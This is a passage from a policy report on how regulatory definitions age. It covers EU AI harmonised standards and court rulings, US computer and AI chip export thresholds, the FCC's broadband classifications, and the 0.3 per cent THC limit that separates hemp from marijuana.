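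Fixed dates were the better choice because, under the Commission's proposal, a committee that includes many of the regulated companies could have influenced when those companies' duties began. Some people interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory already suspected large companies of deliberately causing delays. They offered no proof, and an honest dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 would also have taken time.

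The new dates may still leave companies little time. EN 18286 took three months from adoption to citation. If the logging standard appears at the end of May 2027 and takes as long, the Commission will cite it around the end of August, three months before the duties apply. Companies could start work from the published text, but they would not know whether the Commission would accept it. The Act also lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards fall short, but in February 2026 it had no plans to do so.

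### The two court judgments

The drafting of a nominally voluntary standard matters so much partly because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, as the EU's Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016). An Irish builder had sued a supplier over crushed stone that damaged a building in Dublin. Ireland's Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the European standard for such stone, which a private body had written. The court ruled that it could, because the Commission requests a harmonised standard, supervises its preparation and publishes its reference, and the publication has legal effects. The Commission therefore has to subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring".

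*Public.Resource.Org* (2024) began when two non-profits asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, most of them on toys. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' copyright. The Court of Justice ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosure, because people must be able to read the law that applies to them. The ruling concerned access to documents the Commission held and did not abolish copyright in standards, which shops still sell.

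The Commission reads both judgments as applying only after citation. On that view, it must now disclose EN 18286 to anyone who asks, but may withhold drafts, minutes and experts' contributions, because an uncited draft has no legal effect. This reading fits the court's reasoning, which relies on legal effects, but it means the fullest right of access begins only once the text is settled. The public enquiry comes earlier, but it shows only the draft, not who argued for each clause.

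Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about this in July 2025. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho's decision of 25 November, found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the standards meaningfully before approving them. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness and made a series of non-binding suggestions. The Commission had told her in February that the bodies' structure and rules of procedure were their own internal matters.

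## Computer export controls and the definition of a supercomputer

From 1991 to 2006 the US government used one formula for computing speed to decide which computers were too powerful to sell to countries such as China and Russia without permission. These controls have a longer record than the EU's first AI standard, which is too new for anyone to know how well it will age. They are the closest precedent for AI laws based on training compute, although the export formula measured a machine's speed, and training compute is the total amount of computation used to train a model.

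### From a list of machines to a formula

During the Cold War the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through a committee called CoCom, but supercomputers had a separate arrangement. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) recounts that the United States and Japan agreed in 1984 to control a list of the ten or so fastest machines. The two governments didn't publish the terms, and manufacturers came to think the decisions were arbitrary. In December 1988 the Commerce Department therefore proposed a numerical definition of a supercomputer, set at 160 million floating-point operations a second, the theoretical peak of the 1970s Cray-1.

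Export rules already measured computers in general by their "processing data rate". *Issues in Interpreting the Export Administration Regulations' "Processing Data Rate"*, a paper by Lawrence at NIST, found that new computer designs made this measure hard to apply consistently. In June 1990, CoCom replaced the processing data rate with "composite theoretical performance" (CTP), expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). According to Goodman and colleagues, CTP also counted non-floating-point calculations, adjusted for the length of the numbers a machine handled, and could be used for small computers as well as large ones. In June 1991, the United States and Japan agreed to treat any computer rated at 195 MTOPS or more as a supercomputer.

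In *If You Like Pointless Exercises* (1991), the computer designer Gordon Bell attacked the formula before it came into use. He complained that the rating had "no physical significance", because no machine could achieve it, and that it would bring ordinary workstations under the controls. He proposed standard test programs instead, and a limit that changed over time. Officials had a reason to avoid test programs. According to a later Commerce Department guide, a rating for export control has to be a single number that is easy to work out, independent of software and open to government audit.

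### What the formula counted

The department's Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) sets out the calculation. An exporter first finds how many operations each computing element in the machine can perform per microsecond. The exporter then adjusts for word length, the number of bits in each number:

rating of one element = operations per microsecond × (1/3 + word length / 96)

A 64-bit operation counts as one and a 32-bit operation as two-thirds. The exporter then adds the ratings of the computing elements, counting the fastest in full and each of the others at no more than three-quarters, because processors working together lose some time to coordination.

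Under a note to the formula, exporters do not add up machines connected by a local area network. This exclusion was reasonable in 1994 because an office full of linked computers was not a supercomputer, but it later became the formula's greatest weakness.

The same rule raised the supercomputer limit from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS. American negotiators had wanted 2,000. In January 1996 a broader reform sorted countries into four tiers. Tier 3, with 50 countries including China, Russia, India and Israel, was the one that caused disputes, and the limits from 1996 onwards in this table apply to it:

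| Date announced or enacted | Licence required above (MTOPS) | Notice required above (MTOPS) | Wait before the notice limit rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195, for any supercomputer | none | none |
| February 1994 | 1,500, for any supercomputer | none | none |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military users, 7,000 for civilian | none | none |
| November 1997 | unchanged | 2,000, by statute | none |
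| July 1999 | 6,500 for military users, 12,300 for civilian | 6,500 | 180 days |
| February 2000 | 12,500 for military users, 20,000 for civilian | 12,500 | 180 days |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 180 days |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | 60 days |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | 60 days |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new unit | the same | 60 days |

### Congress adopts a number

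The 1996 reform left exporters to judge whether a customer was military or civilian. In 1997 several computers reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military user in China without a licence, according to *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*. Congress responded that November in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1998. Section 1211, reprinted in the U.S. Code, required anyone planning to export a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country to notify the Commerce Department. If a designated agency objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence.

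The President could raise the 2,000 limit, but had to send Congress a report first and then wait 180 days. The report had to cover whether other countries sold comparable machines, every military use of computers between the old limit and the new one, and the effect of those uses on national security.

Congress had taken the 2,000 MTOPS limit from the 1996 regulation, where it applied to military users. The limit was already low. In a study sponsored by the Commerce and Defense Departments, Goodman and colleagues had estimated that by mid-1995 governments could no longer control the spread of machines below 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They expected that level to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997, and advised a review at least every twelve months. A low limit makes more sense for notices than for licences, because a notice only gives officials a chance to object, but it works only while few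 machines exceed it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Report* (1999) records that Tier 3 countries received 390 such computers in the first reporting year. Manufacturers were about to sell machines above the limit in ordinary shops.

### The Power Mac G4

Apple launched the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer for consumers and designers, on 31 August 1999. TechJunkie's *Was Apple's 1999 Power Mac G4 Really Classified as a Weapon?* gives the 450-megahertz model a rating of 2,775 MTOPS. The formula produces exactly this figure from what the processor could do in one clock cycle:

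- four 32-bit multiplications, which count as 4 × 2/3 = 2.67
- four 32-bit additions, which also count as 2.67
- one 64-bit multiplication and one 64-bit addition, which count as 1 each

2.67 + 0.75 × (2.67 + 1 + 1) ≈ 6.17 per cycle

6.17 × 450 million cycles a second ≈ 2,775 MTOPS

The 32-bit operations came from a unit that Apple promoted for images, sound and video. Without that unit, the rating would have been 1.75 × 450, or about 790 MTOPS. The G4 exceeded the statutory limit because of its multimedia hardware, but most of the scientific work that worried officials depended on 64-bit arithmetic.

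Steve Jobs announced that the US government classified the G4 as a supercomputer because of its speed, and that Apple could not export it to over 50 countries, according to Freethink's *When the Mac was a "munition"*. This overstated the law, because on 3 August the Bureau of Export Administration (1999) had already raised the licence limit for military users in tier 3 countries to 6,500 MTOPS, more than twice the G4's rating. The limit above which exporters had to notify the government was still 2,000 MTOPS, because Congress's 180-day period had not ended. Apple could sell a G4 in China if it notified the Commerce Department and no agency objected.

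That was still a serious obstacle for a mass-market product, since Apple would have had to give notice of each sale and wait ten days. Asiaweek's *iMac, G3, But No G4?* (1999) reported in October that Apple would have to lobby President Clinton for a change. Clinton had already decided on the change in July and sent Congress the report, so the change only had to wait to take effect. CCRE (1999), a coalition of manufacturers that included Apple, complained that the delay was costing its members sales. The limit rose in January 2000, almost five months after the launch.

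The notice limit then kept falling behind the limits the President announced. In August 2000 he announced an increase to 28,000 MTOPS. It applied to licences as soon as the rule appeared in October, but the Federal Register's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) gives 26 February 2001 as the date for notices. By then the President had already announced an increase to 85,000. Congress shortened the wait for new notice limits to 60 days in October 2000, but kept the notice system and the unit of measurement.

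### What the auditors found

GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, reviewed these increases and thought the government had justified them poorly. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that the August 2000 report to Congress covered only 22 of 172 known military uses of computers up to the new limit, and didn't assess what any of those uses would mean for national security. The government set the limit at 28,000 MTOPS because manufacturers expected to sell an eight-processor machine rated at 26,000 within months.

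Two years later, GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) examined the increase from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. The government had told Congress that ten named companies would soon be selling 32-processor servers rated at about 190,000 MTOPS. GAO contacted all ten and found that only one, Unisys, was making them. Several said there was no market. Machines rated at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98 per cent of the Defense Department's computing needs. The Commerce Department had relied on what the industry told it and had not done its own study of foreign availability.

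GAO also criticized the measure itself. By 2000, engineers could link ordinary computers into a cluster with a combined performance of about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit for a single machine. The formula did not count the combined performance because of its note on local networks. A laboratory could buy 25 Power Macs whose ratings added up to 69,375 MTOPS, but each one legally remained a 2,775-MTOPS computer. That total overstates what the cluster could do, since the machines would lose time exchanging results. Government and industry experts told GAO that MTOPS had become "outdated and invalid" even for single machines, because it did not account for factors such as memory speed.

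These criticisms support different conclusions. The State Department argued in 2002 that if anyone could build a 70,000-MTOPS cluster, a limit of 28,000 protected little and raising it would do little harm. But a Defense Department analysis of October 2001 had concluded that a cluster was not comparable to a single powerful machine, and GAO pointed out that clusters were harder to run than to build. Some military problems also could not be divided among many computers. The evidence therefore supports a limit on specialised supercomputers, but the MTOPS rating could not reliably distinguish such machines from a rack of ordinary processors.

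The President still carried out every increase. The statute gave Congress a report and time to object. But the reports did not improve, so the waiting period delayed sales without producing the analysis it was meant to produce.

### Adjusted peak performance

Replacing the measure was harder than raising the limit, because Congress had written composite theoretical performance, measured in MTOPS, into section 1211. In July 2002 Commerce Secretary Donald Evans wrote to GAO that "statutory change is needed to replace or eliminate the MTOPS control metric".

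The government replaced composite theoretical performance in April 2006, although section 1211 still referred to it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) relies on a report the President sent to Congress under that section. The legal obstacle was therefore smaller than Evans had suggested.

An advisory committee of industry and government experts devised the new measure, "adjusted peak performance" (APP). It counts only arithmetic on numbers of at least 64 bits and expresses the result in weighted teraflops, or trillions of operations a second after a weighting:

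APP = weight × number of processors × 64-bit operations per second, in trillions

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. Vector processors, which were typical of specialised supercomputers, apply one instruction to a long row of numbers. The new limit was 0.75. A Power Mac G4 performs two 64-bit operations per cycle, so its rating is 0.3 × 2 × 0.00045, or 0.00027. The new limit was about 2,800 times that rating. Under the old formula, the final limit of 190,000 MTOPS was only 68 times the computer's rating.

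The new formula no longer inflated ratings because of multimedia hardware, and it separated specialised machines from mass-market ones. It was also easier to calculate, usually from published data. The old formula had sometimes required trade secrets, and even then experts could disagree about the result.

Adjusted Peak Performance did not solve the problem of clusters. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), an exporter counts only the fastest single computer in a cluster joined by Ethernet or another standard network. In the guide's example, a cluster of four-processor servers has a rating of 0.00624, however many servers it contains. A Cray XT3 with 1,024 processors of the same speed has a rating of about 1.6, more than twice the licensing limit, because Cray used its own network. A cluster of 256 of the servers would have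 as many processors as the Cray but would need no licence.

The limit was a deliberate concession. Commerce officials cited Chinese clusters already among the world's 500 fastest computers as a reason for setting it there, since controlling parts that anyone could buy would have achieved nothing.

The changeover also showed how many old numbers remained in the regulations. While repeatedly raising the main limit, officials had overlooked a separate 500-MTOPS limit in the rules on licence processing. Another limit, for antiterrorism controls, was 6 MTOPS, roughly the performance of Intel's 386 chip from the 1980s. To convert it, the bureau calculated the 386's rating under the new formula and rounded up to 0.00001 weighted teraflops, without reconsidering the limit itself.

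### The chip limits of 2022 and 2023

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department applied the same approach to AI chips bound for China. A chip needed a licence if it met two conditions:

1. Its processing performance was at least 4,800, calculated as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation.
2. It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

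The A100, a chip that the American company Nvidia then sold widely for training AI models, met both thresholds. It performed 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its rating was 624 × 8 = 4,992. It exchanged data at 600 gigabytes a second.

The rule also redefined "supercomputer" as a system that can perform at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations a second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet. Everything in that space counts, whatever network connects it, so the definition covers the clusters that the earlier formulas left out.

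In November 2022 Nvidia introduced the A800 for Chinese customers. It calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second, so it did not meet the second condition, on data exchange speed, and needed no licence. Lowering the processing limit would not have brought the A800 under the controls, because the chip already exceeded that limit, so officials had to change the definition.

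On 17 October 2023, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that dropped the condition on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, so the processing performance of Nvidia's A800 was enough to require a licence. The rule also added "performance density", which is processing performance divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. A chip with a processing performance of at least 1,600 needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more.

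The density test addressed the old problem of clusters, this time at the level of the chip. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres and a density of about 6.04. If a company split the design into three smaller chips, each would have a performance of 1,664, far below 4,800, but the density would still be 6.04, so all three would need a licence. If it split the design into four, each chip would have a performance of 1,248 and would not need a licence.

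Nvidia then designed the H20. Its performance of 2,368 was just under another of the new rule's limits, 2,400, and its density of about 2.9 was also low enough. But its memory was faster than that of Nvidia's far more powerful H100, so it ran trained models well. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence because of its memory and data-exchange speeds, but in July it said it would grant licences. A January 2026 rule loosened the licensing policy for some stronger chips, including Nvidia's H200, and set limits on both processing performance and memory speed.

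### Why the second revision was faster

The department rewrote the chip definition in about a year, whereas MTOPS lasted more than five years after GAO reported that experts considered it invalid. One difference is that no statute fixed the chip limits. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 leaves such parameters to the executive branch, which could change them without sending Congress a report or waiting. Those requirements caused a delay in 1999, when the same department raised its own licence limit at once but the statutory limit for the same computers took 180 days to change.

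Most of the five-year delay arose inside the American government, before it sought agreement from other countries. GAO reported in 2002 that the official review of alternatives had no deadline and no formal terms of reference. A wait of 60 or 180 days was too short to explain the delay, and international agreement took only eight months. The United States imposed the chip limits alone, but by 2005 changes to the computer limits went through the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, which had 40 members and decided by consensus. The United States proposed the 0.75 limit there in April 2005, and the members agreed to it in December.

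The more likely explanation is that there was little pressure to change the formula. Manufacturers wanted permission to sell faster machines, and a higher limit gave them that without a new formula. The government raised the limit almost a thousandfold between 1994 and 2002, so the poor measure did the industry little harm. In 2023 the government itself wanted change, because a product on sale clearly got around its rule and only a new definition would stop it.

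Rapid policy changes were expensive for Nvidia, which wrote off about $4.5 billion, mostly on H20 stock and purchase commitments, after the April 2025 decision. The government reversed its position three months later. The fiscal 1998 act had protected against sudden relaxation by slowing every threshold increase, while the FRONTIER Act would give officials power only to raise its thresholds. Neither approach would have let the Commerce Department change the measure itself, as it did in October 2023 to cover a product that fell outside the controls.

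## Telecommunications service and information service

In 1980 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) drew a distinction between two kinds of service on telephone lines. That distinction still determines how the federal government may regulate internet access, whereas export officials replaced their formula for computing speed after fifteen years. Between 2002 and 2024 the FCC changed its classification of broadband three times.

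### Computers on the telephone network

Under Title II of the Communications Act of 1934, a telephone company is a "common carrier", which must serve all customers on equal terms and at reasonable prices. By the 1960s businesses were using telephone lines to reach distant computers, and telephone companies were using computers to run their networks. The FCC did not want to regulate data processing, a competitive business, so it needed a way to distinguish data processing from communication.

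The FCC's 1971 rules, known as Computer I, regulated services that used computers to switch messages or circuits, and left data processing to the market. When a service did both, the FCC decided case by case which function predominated. If a carrier's computer relayed orders between a retailer's branches and also updated its stock records, the FCC would have had to judge whether relaying or record-keeping predominated, and a change in the software could have reopened the question. Judge Tamm recounted in *Computer & Communications Industry Ass'n v. Federal Communications Commission* (1982) that new technology made the rules nearly obsolete even as the FCC was putting them into effect.

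After a second inquiry, the FCC adopted the Computer II decision in April 1980. It gave up trying to classify the processing, so it had to regulate either every service that combined transmission with processing or none of them, and it chose none. It called plain transmission "basic" service and kept it under Title II. It called anything more "enhanced" service and left it unregulated. Its main reasons were that competition already protected the customers of enhanced services, and that sorting those services one by one would create uncertainty that kept new companies out.

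The regulation of basic service protected the unregulated market for enhanced services. A carrier had to offer basic service to all customers equally, and if it also sold enhanced services, it had to charge itself the published price for the transmission. AT&T, which dominated the industry, could sell enhanced services only through a separate subsidiary.

In *Net Neutrality and the 1980 2nd Computer Inquiry Decision* (Marcus Spectrum, 2010), Michael Marcus recalls drafting the definitions with Jim Smith, an FCC colleague. Smith's early draft began "with an air of finality we now decide". Marcus had used ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, since 1973. He pointed out that unforeseen technology had defeated Computer I and could make any definition outdated, so the two tried to write definitions that did not depend on a particular technology.

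### From an agency rule to a statute

In 1982 AT&T settled a federal antitrust case by agreeing to give up its local telephone companies. The decree barred those companies from offering "information services", a term it defined in almost the same words that Congress later used. This definition determined which markets a company could enter, whereas the FCC had used the distinction in Computer II to decide which services to regulate. By 1988 the court had relaxed the ban, according to the FCC.

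The Telecommunications Act of 1996 wrote the distinction into statute and returned it to its original purpose. The table's wording for basic service comes from Zuckerbraun (1983), a law journal note, and its description of enhanced service follows the FCC's *Furnishing of enhanced services and customer-premises equipment*.

| Text | Regulated | Not regulated as a common carrier |
|---|---|---|
| Computer II, 1980 | "basic service": "transmission capacity for the movement of information" | "enhanced service": computer processing that acts on the customer's information, supplies different information or involves interaction with stored information |
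| 1996 Act | "telecommunications service": offering the public, for a fee, transmission between points the user specifies, "without change in the form or content" | "information service": "the offering of a capability" for activities such as storing, processing or retrieving information "via telecommunications" |

The 1980 rule described what the service did with information, whereas the 1996 definition describes what the customer becomes able to do, so a company might offer an information service without processing anything itself. The words "via telecommunications" mean that every information service includes transmission, but the definition doesn't specify when that transmission counts as a separate service. The definition also excludes processing used to manage or operate a telecommunications system or service.

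### What Congress assumed about the internet

In the late 1990s more than 90 per cent of households that used the internet dialled in over a telephone line. The telephone company carried the call to an internet provider, which connected the customer to the internet and typically owned no lines of its own. Each company fitted one definition, so Congress had little reason to consider a single company that did both jobs.

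The FCC had separated the two layers before. A notice in the Federal Register (1995) records its earlier finding that networks that send data in packets, as the internet does, could provide a basic service. In the same year the FCC held that AT&T sold both a basic data service called frame relay and an enhanced service built on top of it.

The 1996 Act contains evidence for both sides of the later dispute. Congress wrote in section 230 that the internet had flourished "with a minimum of government regulation", and a definition in that section describes an information service that "provides access to the Internet". But that definition applies only within section 230. Another section requires the FCC to encourage "advanced telecommunications capability" by means that include price caps, a tool of common-carrier regulation.

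In 1998 the FCC told Congress that internet access was an information service. The same year it classified DSL, which sends data quickly over telephone lines, as a telecommunications service. The two decisions were consistent because that DSL service carried data only between the customer's home and an internet provider. Cable companies then began to sell the line and the internet access together.

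### Cable broadband, function by function

Suppose that a cable customer in 2002 types in the address of a news site. The provider's domain name system (DNS) server looks up the numerical address that matches the name. The network carries the request there in packets and brings the page back. If many customers read that site, the provider may keep a copy nearby, a practice called caching. The customer also gets an email account. The statute gives both sides something to say about almost every step:

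| Function | As telecommunications | As an information service |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying packets | moves data the user chose to a point the user chose, unchanged | lets the user retrieve what others have stored |
| DNS look-up | helps to run the network, so the exception applies | processes a name and supplies an address |
| Caching | also helps to run the network | stores information and makes it available |
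| Email account | no serious argument | stores and processes messages |

*Amicus Brief of Former FCC Chief Technologist Jon M. Peha* (2024) calls carrying packets the core function of broadband. Peha argues that bundling applications with packet transmission does not change this, because internet standards require the two to be separable. Marcus also thinks that modern broadband would be "basic" under the definition he drafted, since Verizon delivers Netflix's data without processing or storing it. However, under the Computer II decision, an enhanced service need not change any content and "may simply involve subscriber interaction with stored information".

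Even if everyone agreed on the functions, they could still disagree about what the company "offers". Some could say it offers internet access as a finished product, with transmission as only one component, while others could say it offers transmission with some extras.

### Three reversals

In 2000 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that cable broadband was a telecommunications service. In 2002 the FCC instead classified it as a "single, integrated" information service, because customers used the line, the internet access and the accompanying features together.

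The Supreme Court upheld that decision in *Brand X* (2005) by six votes to three. The majority found the word "offering" ambiguous and deferred to the FCC under the *Chevron* doctrine. Justice Breyer agreed that the FCC's reading was lawful, "though perhaps just barely". Justice Scalia, dissenting, compared the cable companies to a pet shop that sells puppies only with leashes. He wrote that such a shop still offers puppies, so a company that sells transmission only with email still offers transmission. The majority also allowed the FCC to change its position later if the new reading was reasonable and the FCC explained it.

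The policy dispute behind the definitions was about net neutrality, the principle that a broadband provider should not block lawful content or discriminate between the services its customers want to reach. The FCC first tried to enforce the principle without reclassifying broadband. The D.C. Circuit, another federal appeals court, rejected those attempts in 2010 and 2014 and held that the FCC could impose such rules only on common carriers, so the rules then depended on how broadband was classified.

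The FCC reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service in 2015. Free Press' *Intervenors' Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2025), a court filing by supporters of net neutrality, gives two reasons. Customers had replaced their provider's email and storage with services such as Gmail and Dropbox, so they saw broadband as a connection. Providers had also begun to compete with companies such as Netflix, which gave them a motive to interfere with rivals' traffic. The FCC adopted net neutrality rules but waived many other Title II requirements, including price regulation. The D.C. Circuit upheld the decision in 2016.

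In 2017, after a change of president, the FCC returned broadband to the information category and dropped the rules. Few people still relied on their provider for email, so the FCC based its defence of this classification more on DNS and caching. The D.C. Circuit, which had earlier accepted the opposite reading of the same words, upheld the classification in 2019. In April 2024, under another president, the FCC (2024) adopted an order reversing it again. The FCC argued that DNS and caching either fell within the exception for running a network or were separate from the broadband service.

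### The Sixth Circuit's own reading

Two months later, *Loper Bright* ended *Chevron* deference, so the Sixth Circuit relied on its own reading of the statute when it decided *Wireless Internet Serv. Providers Ass'n v. FCC* on 2 January 2025. The court held that *Brand X* was not binding because it had approved a different order.

The judges based their answer on the phrase "offering of a capability". They reasoned that a broadband provider lets its customers retrieve videos from Netflix's servers or posts from Facebook's, so it offers a capability for "retrieving" information, even though other companies store that information. They held that this was enough to make broadband an information service, and set aside the 2024 order without considering DNS or caching.

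One objection is that the same reasoning would cover a telephone line. In 1996 people used ordinary telephone lines to retrieve stored data from America Online and the legal database Westlaw. The Sixth Circuit replied that in a conversation the telephone company transmits what a speaker creates and does not access stored information. Voicemail and call menus involve stored data, but the judges considered them extras that leave the "core standalone offering" of transmission unchanged. That reply is weak because it would apply equally well to broadband, which most customers now buy to reach other companies' services. The court's historical argument is stronger. The FCC had called internet access an information service within two years of the Act and kept that view until 2015, although the internet access it described in 1998 often came with the provider's own email and other services.

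A second part of the ruling matters more for keeping definitions current. In 1993, Congress made certain mobile services common carriers if they connected with "the public switched network", and it expressly left the FCC to define that term. The FCC later extended the term from telephone numbers to internet addresses. The judges rejected this, finding that the phrase meant the telephone network in 1993 and that the FCC's power to define it did not include changing its original meaning. So even an express power to define a term may not let an agency extend it to a new technology.

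### After the ruling

The full Sixth Circuit declined to rehear the case in March 2025, and no judge asked for a vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Denies Rehearing in Net Neutrality Challenge* (2025). The FCC, now with a Republican majority, deleted the rules in July. Free Press (2025) said in August that it and its allies would not appeal to the Supreme Court, where they expected to lose. Broadband Breakfast's *Public Interest Groups Won't Take Net Neutrality Case to Supreme Court Now* (2025) quotes one ally who expected to bring the issue to the Court in a future case, since two other appeals courts had ruled differently.

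The ruling also had a disadvantage for broadband companies. The Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) explains that the FCC probably cannot override state net neutrality laws, because appeals courts have held that it cannot displace state rules where it has no authority itself. In 2026 a Minneapolis suburb used the classification to oppose a broadband provider's request for federal help in a franchise dispute (Law360, *Bid For FCC Preemption 'Dead On Arrival,' Minn. City Says*). A cable industry group maintains that the FCC can still stop states from regulating prices (Law360, *Cable Biz Insists FCC Can Preempt Broadband Rate Regs*). California has accepted $1.8 billion in federal broadband money but says it does not have to stop enforcing its net neutrality law (Law360, *Calif. OK With Broadband Rules, But Not Net Neutrality Limits*).

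### A quarrel over words, or room to grow

This lock-in is unusual because the categories stayed fixed while their application kept changing. Later texts reused the distinction, which was easy to apply when separate companies sold the line and the access. Providers that sell both together have since largely replaced those companies. Congress has not changed the definitions. The Congressional Research Service lists several bills from 2019 and 2020 that would have written net neutrality rules into the Act without making broadband a telecommunications service. A 2022 bill would have added broadband to the definition of that service. None became law. The difficulty was that amending these definitions would decide the policy, so neither side could treat an amendment as a technical update.

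Critics of the old categories say that they turned a policy question into an argument about vocabulary. The last three classifications support this view, since they followed changes of administration while the statutory words stayed the same. In 2024 the FCC also waived most of the requirements that came with the telecommunications label, because it wanted only a small part of Title II but had to claim the whole category to get it. Free Press, which won in 2015 and lost in 2025, concludes that the back-and-forth "has not been good for anyone".

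Defenders of the unregulated category credit it with the growth of the internet. They can point to the finding in section 230, the nearly two decades after 1996 when the FCC kept internet access out of Title II, and the more than 90 per cent of American households that now have broadband. In 1988 the FCC also kept exempting enhanced services from the access charges that long-distance telephone companies paid to local ones. The Free State Foundation's *The Sixth Circuit's Denial of Rehearing Should Be Net Neutrality's Death Knell* (2025) welcomed the end of what it called a "public utility-like" regime.

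That evidence is good for the early years, but it supports regulating telecommunications services as well as leaving information services unregulated. Dial-up providers could grow without owning lines because common-carrier law kept the telephone network open to them. The evidence is much weaker when applied to companies that also own the lines. The growth of broadband also does not show how Title II would have affected it, since the FCC applied the 2015 classification for less than three years and without price regulation.

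The distinction worked well while different companies sold the two layers, but it became hard to apply when cable companies combined them. By the time of *Brand X* in 2005, Congress could see that its definitions did not settle the case. It could have written the rules it wanted for broadband directly, as the 2019 bills proposed, without changing the definitions.

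## Hemp and the 0.3 per cent THC limit

The number that separates hemp from marijuana in American law began as a way to classify plants, whereas the FCC wrote its definitions to regulate. In 1976 Ernest Small, a Canadian government scientist, and Arthur Cronquist of the New York Botanical Garden published *A Practical and Natural Taxonomy for Cannabis*. They divided the species into two subspecies according to whether tetrahydrocannabinol (THC), its main intoxicating compound, made up more or less than 0.3 per cent of a sample's dry weight. Since 2018 that figure has determined whether US federal law treats cannabis as a farm crop or as a controlled drug.

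### Sorting the plants

Small began working on cannabis in 1970, when Canada's health ministry wanted a standard supply of marijuana for research and answers to botanical questions that mattered in criminal cases. By 1971 he had more than 400 stocks of seed, including some that police had confiscated.

Most American drug laws prohibited *Cannabis sativa*, so defendants claimed in court that their plants belonged to another species, *C. indica* or *C. ruderalis*. Small (1975) recounts in *American law and the species problem in Cannabis* that he and Cronquist often testified for the prosecution. Small maintained that cannabis was a single species, so in his view any line between hemp and drug plants had to fall within that species.

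A chemical limit offered a clearer test than appearance for telling hemp from intoxicating cannabis. For *A Numerical Taxonomic Analysis of Cannabis with Special Reference to Species Delimitation*, Small, Jui and Lefkovitch grew 2,500 plants from 232 populations in one garden and scored them on 47 attributes. One statistical method separated the intoxicating populations fairly well, but the populations as a whole formed a continuum. They also judged that nobody could reliably tell the potency of a plant found in nature from its shape.

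Small and Cronquist set the limit in a sentence quoted by Global Ganja Report: "we arbitrarily adopt a concentration of 0.3%" of delta-9 THC, the main form of the compound, in "young, vigorous leaves of relatively mature plants".

In *Dr. Ernest Small*, a December 1999 interview with Clarke, Small made the choice sound less arbitrary. He said that his team had grown several hundred seed stocks, sorted them into two groups by features other than THC, and calculated that 0.3 per cent best separated the groups. Both accounts can be true, since a calculation can find the best dividing point on a continuum even if there is no natural break there. The limit does not mark the level at which cannabis becomes intoxicating on either account. Small noted that some authorities put that level at 0.9 per cent. He also warned that a single plant could be above 0.3 per cent at one time of day or season and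 below it at another.

Later descriptions changed the part of the plant to be tested. *A classification of endangered high-THC cannabis (Cannabis sativa subsp. indica) domesticates* (McPartland and Small, 2020) describes the 1976 limit as applying to the dried flowering tops of female plants. Flowers contain more THC than leaves, according to *Tetrahydrocannabinol Levels in Hemp (Cannabis sativa) Germplasm Resources* (Small and Marcus, 2003). The same limit therefore became stricter, because a plant that passed on its leaves could fail on its flowers.

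### From a journal to criminal law

| Year | Law | THC limit | What the limit decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | European Community farm rules | 0.3% | which hemp varieties qualified for support |
| 1998 | Canadian hemp regulations | 0.3% | what licensed farmers could grow |
| 1999 | EU farm rules | 0.2% | which hemp varieties qualified for support |
| 2014 | US farm act | 0.3% | what universities and state agencies could grow for research |
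| 2018 | US farm act | 0.3% | what counted as hemp and not as a controlled drug |
| 2023 | EU farm rules | 0.3% | which hemp varieties qualified for support |

Canadian officials used the 0.3 per cent THC limit before it was in their regulations. Media Awareness Project's *Scientist defends industrial hemp* reports that the agriculture ministry issued licences for experimental plots on condition that growers destroy any plants above the limit. The US states of Kentucky, Oregon, Colorado and California adopted the same limit before Congress did, while West Virginia chose 1 per cent in 2002.

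The EU's changes show that the limit could move. Global Ganja Report says that many people in the trade believe French growers were behind the cut to 0.2 per cent, wanting to protect their market share as Hungary, a major producer, prepared to join the EU. That account comes from a hemp lawyer and a seed breeder, who offer no documents, but no new finding about intoxication explains the cut either. The EU returned to 0.3 per cent in January 2023. The limit is as high as 1 per cent in some other places, including Switzerland, Uruguay and several Australian states, according to *Medical Cannabis and Industrial Hemp Tissue Culture*.

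A low limit restricts which hemp farmers can grow. Small and Marcus tested 167 seed stocks, most of them from Europe, that breeders might have used to develop hemp for North America, and found 43 per cent unsuitable because they reached or exceeded the limit. Small, who proposed the 0.3 per cent figure, calls it "a hindrance to the industry today" in *Statement on the Regulated Maximum of THC in Industrial Hemp Inflorescence* (2021). He writes that he chose it on "strictly taxonomic considerations" and would now prefer 1 per cent, roughly the concentration at which the plant can intoxicate. He had raised this with Health Canada, which did not think it merited action.

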